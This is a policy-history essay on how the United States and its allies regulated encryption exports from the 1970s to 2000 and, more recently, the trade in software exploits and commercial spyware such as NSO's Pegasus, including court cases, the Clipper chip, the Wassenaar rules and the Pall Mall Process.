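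A fixed limit on key length also becomes outdated as computers get faster. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Yet even weak encryption can frustrate an intelligence agency if enough people use it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording and can't decrypt them in that time. A 40-bit limit therefore allowed products that were too weak for many businesses but could still have caused the NSA serious trouble. The 2000 rules relied mainly on who was buying and how the product was sold.

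### Punishing harmful use

Lawmakers could instead leave the program unregulated and punish people who do harm with it. Virginia, for example, makes it a separate offence to use encryption wilfully to further a crime. Laws against carrying lock picks with intent to burgle are similar. Export law also has criminal penalties, but they punish people for exporting without permission, whether or not anyone used the product to do harm.

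Under a use-based rule, the Ohio firm can sell its program without filing anything or waiting for approval. If an extortionist in São Paulo uses the program to encrypt a hospital's records and demands a ransom, prosecutors must prove what he did and what he intended, and he can defend himself and appeal. The firm can keep selling the program unless prosecutors show that someone at the firm knowingly helped him. The hospital suffers the harm before the law can act, and if the extortionist lives somewhere that won't extradite him, he may never stand trial.

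This approach also can't address the main reason for the encryption controls. According to Diffie and Landau, most American interception targets foreign governments, many of them friendly, rather than criminals. A Brazilian diplomat who encrypts a cable commits no crime, so a law against criminal use of encryption would not help the NSA read it.

### Duties on the maker or provider

The government can also allow sales but regulate how companies design or run their products. A 1994 law lets it require American telephone carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Police still need legal authority for each wiretap. Carriers don't have to decrypt what their customers have encrypted unless they supplied the encryption and can undo it.

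The Ohio firm isn't a carrier, so that law doesn't apply to it. But if Congress required every maker of encryption software to keep a spare key for the police, the firm would spend months building secure storage for the keys before it could sell anything. It would then need someone to answer court orders. It wouldn't have to name its customers in advance, and it could probably challenge the regulator's decisions in court.

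A fine or a court order might stop the program's sales, but customers might also stop buying it. Dentists in Brazil may not want a program that American police can open when they could use a German one that has no extra key for police. Foreign availability isn't part of the legal test here, but it can still determine whether the rule works.

### The case for the arms licence

Requiring an arms licence looks absurd to the Ohio firm, but it makes more sense for a missile guidance system. Licensing lets officials stop a shipment at once, while a prosecutor usually has to wait until someone has at least attempted a crime. Officials also don't have to prove that a particular buyer will do harm, which they often can't do until it is too late. The argument for licensing is in one respect stronger for software, because nobody can recall a copy.

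Secrecy also matters, because officials who had to show in open court that a foreign encryption product was as good as an American one might reveal which products the NSA could break. Giving exporters a right to a full explanation could therefore destroy the intelligence advantage that the export control was meant to protect.

A government can have reasons to restrict a weapon's export even when foreign suppliers sell something similar. It may not want its own country's weapons used against its soldiers or by a brutal regime. If every supplier sold because others would, none would ever refuse. The foreign product may also cost more, arrive later or work less well.

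Diffie and Landau opposed the encryption controls but judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in place. For much of that time, nearly all the buyers were governments and armies. A seller could name its customer, and a delay of several months inconvenienced few private businesses.

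## What happened when encryption was controlled as a munition?

After 1945 the United States classed all cryptography, the making and use of secret codes, as a munition. This included voice scramblers too weak for military use. Few people had reason to object while nearly all the buyers were governments. Diffie and Landau explain that the United States also accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy, so a customer it refused had few other places to buy. The classification became a problem when banks and software companies also began to need encryption.

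### Encryption leaves the military

In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had developed, for sensitive but unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the NSA influenced the design. The key shrank from 128 bits to 56, which made the cipher much easier to break by trying keys, but other NSA suggestions strengthened it against an attack that few outsiders knew about. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. One part of the government was therefore recommending a cipher to companies while another part controlled its export as a munition.

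Meanwhile, academics found a way for two people to exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key, as earlier ciphers had required. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, in which each person has a linked pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. An online shop can therefore receive a card number safely from a customer it has never dealt with. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman turned the idea into a working system, RSA.

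The NSA tried to control this research and mostly failed. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk on Hellman's work could break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a professor's patent application, and later lifted it. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly that the government had too little power over outside cryptography. But according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that applying the arms-traffic rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent it papers before publishing them, and by 1982 it had received 25 papers.

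Control over products lasted 20 years longer, and it affected Americans as well as foreigners. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Designers had to build security into a system from the start, because adding it to a finished product worked badly. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export cost extra, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Congress never passed a law against strong encryption at home, but the export rules kept it out of many products Americans bought.

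### What 40 bits meant

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using either of two approved ciphers, with keys of no more than 40 bits, would get quick export approval.

A 40-bit key is one of 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. The 1992 personal computer that needed about a month to try them all tested roughly 400,000 keys a second, and on average would find the right one halfway through. In 1993, a panel of experts reviewing a government cipher estimated that in 36 years an 80-bit key would cost the same to break as a 56-bit key did then. The 24 extra bits double the number of possible keys 24 times, so the panel was assuming that the cost of a given search halves every 18 months.

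| Key length | Possible keys | Time for a 1992 PC to try them all | When a PC could do it in a month, at the panel's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | About a month | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 5,500 years | 2016 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | 2124 |

A serious attacker with 10,000 PCs in 1992 could have tried every 40-bit key in about four minutes and every 56-bit key in six or seven months. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 26 million years, even with a billion computers that were each a billion times faster than a 1992 PC.

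The deal therefore gave businesses encryption that a patient amateur could break, but companies need to keep product plans secret for more than a month and personnel records for decades. According to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), big firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus responded by making separate versions of their products for foreign customers, with "export-grade" encryption or none at all.

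### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, released the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies soon reached users abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations. A federal grand jury in San Jose heard the case, and the government then dropped it without explanation.

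In the meantime, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the program's text as programmers write it, as a book. The typeface was chosen to be easy for scanners to read, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government didn't try to stop the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that this had something to do with the end of the investigation. Their guess is reasonable, but the grand jury gave no reasons.

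Export control works best against a company that the government can locate and that has something to lose. Officials could pressure Lotus by holding up its licences, but by the time they investigated Zimmermann, his program was already abroad, and prosecuting him wouldn't have brought it back.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the first backed by a major corporation's marketing, and officials worried that a mass market in such phones would defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed using the Clipper chip in telephones instead.

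The chip contained Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government split in two. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, would hold one half and the Treasury Department the other. Every encrypted call carried a "law enforcement access field". Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the chip's key and use them with this field to unscramble the call. This arrangement is called key escrow. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy enough devices containing it that others would follow.

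Clipper treated encryption as both a tool and a weapon. The public would get better encryption than the market offered, and the government would keep the power to decrypt messages. Few people outside government liked it. Only 2 of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, and in a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans were opposed. Critics didn't trust the government with the keys, and security researchers pointed out that any store of keys would attract thieves. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

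The government adopted Clipper anyway, as a voluntary federal standard, in February 1994, but the chip sold poorly. A few months after the adoption, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could defeat the access field by brute force and keep the strong encryption. The chip could therefore protect criminals from the police, which its designers had meant to prevent.

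Officials then proposed software versions of key escrow, in which approved private companies would hold the keys. In return, exporters could use keys of up to 64 bits. Industry and privacy groups rejected these proposals too. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission opposed it.

### A new label in 1996

In the summer of 1996 the National Research Council published an 18-month study that Congress had ordered. Thirteen of the study's sixteen experts held security clearances, and opponents of the controls expected them to side with the administration. The experts concluded instead that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily.

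In November President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the dual-use list. The conditions he attached in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) preserved most of the old policy, although the move looks like a change from a weapon frame to something closer to a tool frame.

The most important condition exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test. Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers. He openly told Congress the same in a letter.

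He also ordered officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and to disregard any information it might convey. This mattered because dual-use rules normally leave published material alone. If software is a machine that happens to consist of text, publishing it doesn't free it. The implementing rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), came from the Commerce agency that then ran the dual-use list. Together with the order, it set encryption apart from other civilian software in several ways:

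| | Other dual-use software | Encryption software from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners already sell an equivalent | Exporter could ask for relief on that ground | Officials could ignore it |
| Author has published it | Generally free | Free on paper, controlled in electronic form |
| Foreign product contains a little American code | Exempt below a threshold | No exemption |
| Justice Department's role in licensing | No vote | A vote |

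Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless they qualified for an exception. One exception allowed a company to export 56-bit products, but only if it promised to develop or sell products that let officials recover the text without the user's knowledge. The Bureau would check the company's progress every six months, and the offer would end after two years. The Bureau wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls", and the licensing staff also moved over from the State Department.

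Encryption's label changed in 1996, but most of the policy changed more than three years later. This fits poorly with the view that reclassifying a technology changes how governments treat it. Moving control of encryption to the Commerce Department may still have helped indirectly, since Commerce has more reason to care about sales and was loosening its own rules by 2000.

The language officials used in public seems to have mattered more. They could hardly defend spying on friendly governments, so, according to Diffie and Landau, they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Because officials had made a case about crime, their proposals drifted towards what police need, which is access to one suspect's messages under a court order. Intelligence agencies wanted to search large volumes of traffic secretly, and they argued less for the proposals as these became less useful to them.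 This account comes from two opponents and isn't supported by internal memos, but it is a plausible example of a frame that began as a justification and then limited the people using it.

### Is source code speech?

Three people challenged the controls in court on the ground that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects.

In 1994, Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. Officials said yes. When he asked about a disk containing the same code, they ruled that it was a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey refused to review the ruling on the disk because Congress had barred courts from doing so. He considered Karn's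 free-speech claim but rejected it, treating the control as neutral about the content of the code, which made it easier to uphold. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the export rules had moved to the Commerce Department.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program of fewer than four printed pages, partly as a joke about the regulators. Export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. Snuffle turned any such function into an encryption program, which Bernstein thought showed that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

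In December 1996, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in his challenge to the arms rules. Clinton had just moved control of encryption to the Commerce Department (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997). Bernstein added Commerce to his suit and won again. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can make a computer do something. The majority replied that a small amount of functionality doesn't remove speech protection, and that computers would soon obey spoken commands too. Under the licensing rules, officials could refuse a license whenever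 they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Cases referred to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the result. The majority held that licensing publication this way was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software isn't expressive.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had treated an uncommon use of encryption code as the typical one. He reasoned that nearly everyone who downloads the code wants to encrypt something, and that a few keystrokes turn it into a working program. An academic might have a good claim for his own article, but Nelson saw that as no reason to strike down the whole scheme. Both sides accepted that source code is a text and a device, but they disagreed about which description should govern when the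 two conflict.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then issued new export rules and asked the court to declare the dispute moot, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he also feared that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class. A trial judge held that the code's function outweighed its expression. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that national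 security can outweigh free speech if the government proves that the danger is real and that the rule will reduce it. The record didn't settle that question, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new rules.

Only the Supreme Court could have given an answer for the whole country, and no case reached it. In all three cases, officials rewrote the rules before the courts had finished. They had commercial and political reasons to do so, even without a legal strategy to keep the cases from the Supreme Court. But Diffie and Landau say the government was delighted to avoid a ruling there, because it had feared that the Court would strike down its control over source code entirely.

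### The rules give way

The administration had loosened the export limits in stages, freeing most 56-bit products in September 1998 and dropping the demand for key-recovery plans. By then users around the world wanted 128-bit encryption instead.

A bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but short of the two-thirds (290 votes) needed to override the veto Clinton had promised. By 1999 the bill had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which avoided a statute that would have limited its discretion.

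The January 2000 regulations largely freed retail encryption products from export controls, whatever their key length. They kept restrictions on equipment for national communications networks, the main targets of American interception. Programmers could post open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, if they told the government. The European Union removed controls among its members and close partners in June, and the United States matched it in July.

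Several pressures had built up. Online shopping needed encryption. Open-source programs came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries, so there was no single manufacturer to license, and foreigners could add encryption once the programs had left the United States. The armed forces wanted cheap commercial software with good security, but manufacturers wouldn't build in that security unless they could also export it.

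### Did the controls work?

Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, both in the United States and abroad. They know the subject well, and because they opposed the policy, they had no reason to exaggerate its effect. They argue convincingly that it worked because most people used whatever security came with their software, most software came from American companies, and those companies shipped weak encryption.

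This also answers part of the objection that foreign encryption was available anyway. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with quality on average comparable to that of American products. Yet most people didn't use them. A Brazilian office running American word-processing and email programs, for example, would have had to find a foreign encryption product and make it work with them. An army or a careful drug cartel would take the trouble, so the controls probably did most to keep the messages of ordinary and careless users readable, which was valuable to an agency that sifts messages in bulk.

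It is much harder to estimate how much encryption people would have used without the controls. Diffie and Landau also blame the slow spread of encryption on the difficulty of building it into networks and on its small benefit until nearly everyone has it. In the 2005 version of their paper, five years after the main controls ended, they still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule. That line may be left over from an earlier draft. If it isn't, the controls were only one cause among several. Only people with access to classified records could say what the NSA learned from the messages it could read.

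The costs are also uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Nobody can check this projection because the government lifted most of the controls within two years. The institute also wasn't neutral, since it had joined a brief in the Bernstein case alongside civil liberties groups.

The damage to security is easier to document, although it took 15 years to appear. Software makers had built the weak export ciphers into web browsers and servers, and many never took them out. In March 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack in which someone between a browser and a website tricks them into using an export-grade 512-bit RSA key. By then attackers could crack such a key within hours and steal passwords. The flaw exposed traffic between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands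 of websites, possibly millions. In May researchers found Logjam, another attack that forces connections to use export-grade keys.

Kehl and colleagues, who campaign for strong encryption, call both flaws a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export grades. The weak options existed because of the export rules, and they put Americans at risk along with everyone else. Engineers also deserve some of the blame for leaving these obsolete options enabled for 15 years.

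Judged by whether they reduced the targeted use without doing too much harm, the controls did well while encryption was a government product and much worse in the 1990s. They probably still gave the NSA some extra years of readable traffic in that decade, but they left the public with weak security just as people were starting to bank and shop online.

### What remains

Equipment designed for military use is still a munition, and commercial encryption is still a dual-use good to which the foreign-availability procedure does not apply. President George W. Bush kept the 1996 order's delegations of authority in force in August 2001 (Federal Register, 2001). The exception therefore remains, although the strict policy it was written to protect has ended.

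The settlement faced its hardest test a few weeks after Bush's order, when Senator Judd Gregg responded to the 11 September attacks by calling for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA had approved the 2000 rules knowing that it would lose access to some messages.

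The argument behind Clipper has lasted too. In 2014 Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. James Comey, the director of the FBI, asked Congress to make companies keep a way in for investigators with a warrant. Amber Rudd, then the British home secretary, made a similar case in 2017. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, suggested in 2018 that a country able to put a man on the moon could build secure access for the police. Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, likened that reasoning to saying that such a country could also put a man on the sun.

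Much like Clipper's designers, these officials wanted to require companies to be able to unlock encrypted data, regardless of what they exported. American law has not imposed such a duty on makers of encryption in general. Australia went further at the end of 2018, when its parliament passed a law on access to encrypted messages. Malcolm Turnbull, who had promoted the law as prime minister, had told critics that the laws of mathematics were commendable but that only Australian law applied in Australia.

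## Can the trade in software exploits be regulated like an arms trade?

Police who can't make a company unlock a suspect's phone can sometimes buy an exploit, which uses a vulnerability (a flaw in the phone's software) to get in. A flaw the software's maker hasn't heard of is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker finds out, it can send users a fix that stops the exploit from working on every device that installs it, so a zero-day keeps its full value only while it stays secret.

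### From finder to government customer

Someone who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward. Martin and Willis (2015), two Google employees, wrote that their company had paid outside researchers more than $4 million. The finder can also sell to a broker, who resells to customers such as spy agencies. Some defence contractors do this work in-house. Trenchant, a unit of the American company L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States government and its allies.

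A few companies build exploits into finished spyware, so that a police force can break into phones without employing its own hackers. The best-known example, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, lets a government customer read and listen to a target's private communications.

The governments that would have to regulate the exploit trade also benefit from it. They buy zero-days for criminal investigations, espionage and military attacks, and sometimes to improve their own defences. An agency that reports a flaw to the software's maker loses its exploit, but if it keeps quiet, everyone who uses the software stays exposed, including the people the agency is supposed to protect.

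Outsiders know little about prices, but some brokers advertise what they will pay. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offers tens of millions of dollars for exploits against Android phones and iPhones, according to SecurityWeek. That is several times the total Google had paid outside researchers by 2015, which helps explain why someone who finds a flaw might not report it. But advertised prices are meant to attract sellers, and real payments may be much lower. Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive, sold Operation Zero at least eight exploits or parts of exploits for a total that CyberScoop put at millions of dollars.

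### Spyware joins the dual-use list

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments had spied on dissidents with Western products. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and that campaigners pressed Britain to restrict exports of spyware. In 2013 the British and French governments took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

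The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. They revise the lists every December by consensus, and each state then writes the changes into its own export law. Exporting a listed item requires a licence but isn't banned. The group can't force a member to act. Russia is a member. Israel isn't, but its export law adopts the lists automatically.

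The members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, defining it as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The licence requirement applied to the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and to the "technology" for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. Otherwise, victims might have violated arms controls by crossing a border with an infected phone.

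In *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, Privacy International cautiously welcomed the change. The campaign for arms-style controls had come largely from people worried for dissidents, whereas intelligence agencies had been the main defenders of the encryption controls.

### The American draft

The word "technology" caused the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that takes over her own router, then emails the program to the company with an explanation. She is trying to get the flaw fixed, but she has also sent technology for developing intrusion software to a foreign country.

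The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft of the American version of the control, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, and could have demanded parts of an applicant's source code. They admitted they didn't know what effect the rule would have.

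The proposed rule drew almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. Martin and Willis thought Google might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations between colleagues of different nationalities. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, complained in his comment that the government's attempts to clarify the language had left it as broad and ambiguous as before (Bratus, 2015). Even Privacy International, which wanted spyware controlled, concluded in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked clear protection for research.

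The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In 2016 the United States tried to narrow the Wassenaar text itself but failed to get consensus. It succeeded in December 2017.

Some of the warnings may have been exaggerated. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks, wrote that the original text could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, by days or weeks. But she gave no example of a delay that had actually happened, although she wrote that every member except the United States had already put the controls into national law. Officials elsewhere may have read the text more narrowly than Commerce did, or defenders may have sent their emails without asking anyone. The American draft was probably a bigger problem than the international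 text, since Commerce had also removed existing exemptions for commercial products and offered none for research.

### Exemptions that depend on purpose

The 2017 changes exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it. The members also narrowed the entry on software to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary updates that a device's owner has authorised.

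The Boston researcher can now email the router company freely. If she sends the same files to a broker in Moscow, she may need a licence. If she posts them on her website, American export rules generally don't apply, because they exempt published software. The rules for encryption in 1996 were stricter, and publishing a program electronically didn't exempt it. Under the current rules, she may need permission to sell an exploit secretly to one buyer but not to publish it where any criminal can use it. This makes some sense because publication also warns the maker, but users remain exposed until they install a fix.

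The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the new text to US law and took effect in March 2022. The rule requires licences for these items but waives the requirement for most sales through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception doesn't cover a small group of heavily restricted countries, government customers in a longer list of countries, or some private customers in countries that raise particular security concerns. Banks, insurers and hospitals in that last group of countries can mostly still buy without a licence. An American company could sell a testing tool to a private firm in Israel without a licence, but would generally need one to sell it to an Israeli ministry.

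The exception also does not apply, whatever the country, if the seller knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission, as spyware customers do.

| | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where a licence is needed | Every country except Canada | Depends on the country, the customer and the intended use |
| Reporting a flaw to its maker | Possibly needs a licence | Exempt |
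| Selling a testing tool to a foreign bank | Needs a licence | Usually no licence |
| Officials' forecast of the burden | Unknown | About 170 more licence applications a year |
| Public comments | Almost 300 | 12 |

The forecast of 170 is rough, because officials had to estimate part of it from general trade figures. But Google alone had expected to need many times that number under the draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) also records a drop in comments, which suggests that most objectors were satisfied or had at least stopped worrying.

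The Commerce Department announced the rule under the title *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). The title was accurate in that the United States had no such entry before, but officials had spent six years narrowing the rule to affect fewer people. Exploit tools specially designed for intelligence work could still fall under the munitions list, as before.

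### Going after the companies

Less than three weeks after publishing the rule, Commerce added NSO Group and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, to its export blacklist. American suppliers now needed a licence to send them controlled goods or technology, and applications faced a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). This approach was simpler than the rule because officials didn't have to define intrusion software, and it posed no risk to researchers who reported bugs.

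A blacklist of this kind restricts what a company can buy from America, but it doesn't stop the company from selling spyware to a foreign government. Some members of Congress still want to use it, and in September 2026 they asked the Commerce Department to blacklist Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire firm, according to Techdirt.

Private companies can also sue. WhatsApp, whose users NSO had targeted, won a jury award of $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the judge found the award excessive but barred NSO from targeting the app's users. The order may matter more to NSO than the money, since spyware that can't get in through a popular messaging app is a worse product.

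Williams, an Australian who was Trenchant's general manager, was criminally prosecuted for stealing exploit components over three years and selling them to Operation Zero, a broker that also promised him money for continuing support. His employer could sell the components only to the American government and selected allies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* put the loss he admitted causing at $35 million. He reportedly blamed one of his own developers for a leak and fired him. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, and he had to give up $1.3 million, a house and other property. Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) reported that the Treasury sanctioned the broker's network the same day. Such sanctions generally freeze any assets in the United States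 and forbid Americans to do business with the people named.

Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The charge applied because the exploits belonged to his employer. If he had found the same flaws on his own, prosecutors would have needed export or sanctions law instead. The case therefore gives little evidence about how well the 2021 rule works. It does show that an exploit can leak from a company that restricts its customers as strictly as any arms maker, and Williams was sentenced only after the Russians had the code.

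### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France, which had proposed the 2013 controls, began another international effort, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning tools for getting into devices or networks remotely without permission. Companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside states. Its first result was the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which describes itself as voluntary and non-binding.

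Unlike Wassenaar, the code addresses states as buyers and users of these tools as well as regulators. A government that follows it should examine its own purchases and police, which export licences do not cover. According to Just Security's *One Step Forward?*, 21 countries signed at the Paris conference in April 2025. The number reached 25 that month, and Belgium had joined by October. The organisers then began consulting on a second code, for industry.

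The code seems unlikely to stop a government that wants to spy on its opponents. States that sign can't be punished for ignoring it, and those with the worst records have no need to sign. Martin (2025) reported in *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* that there were doubts among participants about whether the companies would take part, and described their market as growing. Still, a government can influence sellers through its own buying. If enough large customers refuse to deal with a vendor that sells to abusive regimes, the vendor has a reason to stop.

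### Spyware after the controls

Neither approach has stopped the abuse that led to the 2013 controls. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that examines infected phones, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. At least 14 people in Serbia, including activists and opposition politicians, faced attacks with advanced spyware that year, though not all the attacks involved Pegasus. The United States had blacklisted NSO almost five years earlier.

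Pegasus might have spread further without the blacklist. Citizen Lab's confirmed infections can't show whether it would have, because researchers find only the cases where a victim becomes suspicious and hands over a phone. Confirmed cases could fall because there is less spying or because the spyware is better hidden.

The evidence for the licensing rules isn't much better. The forecast of 170 applications shows that the burden on American companies should be small, but not that officials refused any sales to abusive governments. NSO is an Israeli company, so Israeli officials matter more to its exports than American ones. Israel's law had automatically adopted the 2013 entry, and in early 2016 the government tried to define intrusion software more strictly. A few months later, according to Hinck, the government substantially weakened its licensing requirements instead.

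Export controls are also designed to cover only sales that cross a border, so they miss Operation Zero's sales to the Russian government. Russia accepted the 2013 entry, which required the group's consensus, but could still buy from a domestic broker without breaking it.

Measures against companies burden lawful users less than licensing does. Blacklisting NSO created no paperwork for defenders, while the licensing approach took from 2013 to 2022 to reach a form that American researchers could accept. But officials can only blacklist companies they know about, and a new company can open under another name.

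### Weapons, research or customers

People who see exploits as weapons have a good case. Armies and spies buy them to carry out attacks, and a government can't get one back once an enemy has it. Williams's sentence makes more sense if he sold something like a missile component than if he sold an ordinary business secret.

Unlike a missile, an exploit can also help the software's maker find and fix a flaw. Treating that knowledge as an arms secret protects the public but also keeps the exploit usable. Bratus and Google's staff were right that a rule that slows down bug reports makes users less safe, even if it is meant only to slow down spies.

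Calling exploits research doesn't fully settle how to regulate them either. Researchers and Operation Zero's suppliers may do identical technical work, but nobody in the Williams case planned to have the flaws fixed. The 2017 text sensibly makes the controls depend on who will receive the information and why. By then the controls on the dual-use list had become partly based on use.

The third view is that the customer matters most. Freedom House, an American group that promotes democracy, points out that targets of spyware have included members of the European Parliament, British officials, American diplomats and a Polish politician. Police with a judge's warrant can use spyware to catch a kidnapper, but a ruling party can use the same spyware to follow its rivals.

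Poland is the best current test. On 1 December 2026 prosecutors there said they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government. The next day the prime minister, Donald Tusk, who says he was a target, alleged that NSO had "had full access" to the information collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company has said for years that it can't see what its customers collect, and Tusk has political reasons to make the old government look bad. But Amnesty International, which has analysed NSO's internal documents, says the company runs the delivery systems and monitors its customers' systems. If so, NSO is well placed to notice abuse and cut a customer off, and has less excuse for not doing so.

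Poland belongs to the European Union and to Wassenaar, so a licensing officer working from a list of trusted countries would probably have approved the sale. The customer view explains this failure better than the other two, and it points to remedies such as warrants, independent courts and prosecutions of officials. These remedies are difficult to get. The Polish charges came after voters had removed the ruling party, and elsewhere in Europe victims face years in court while governments plead national security, according to *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026).

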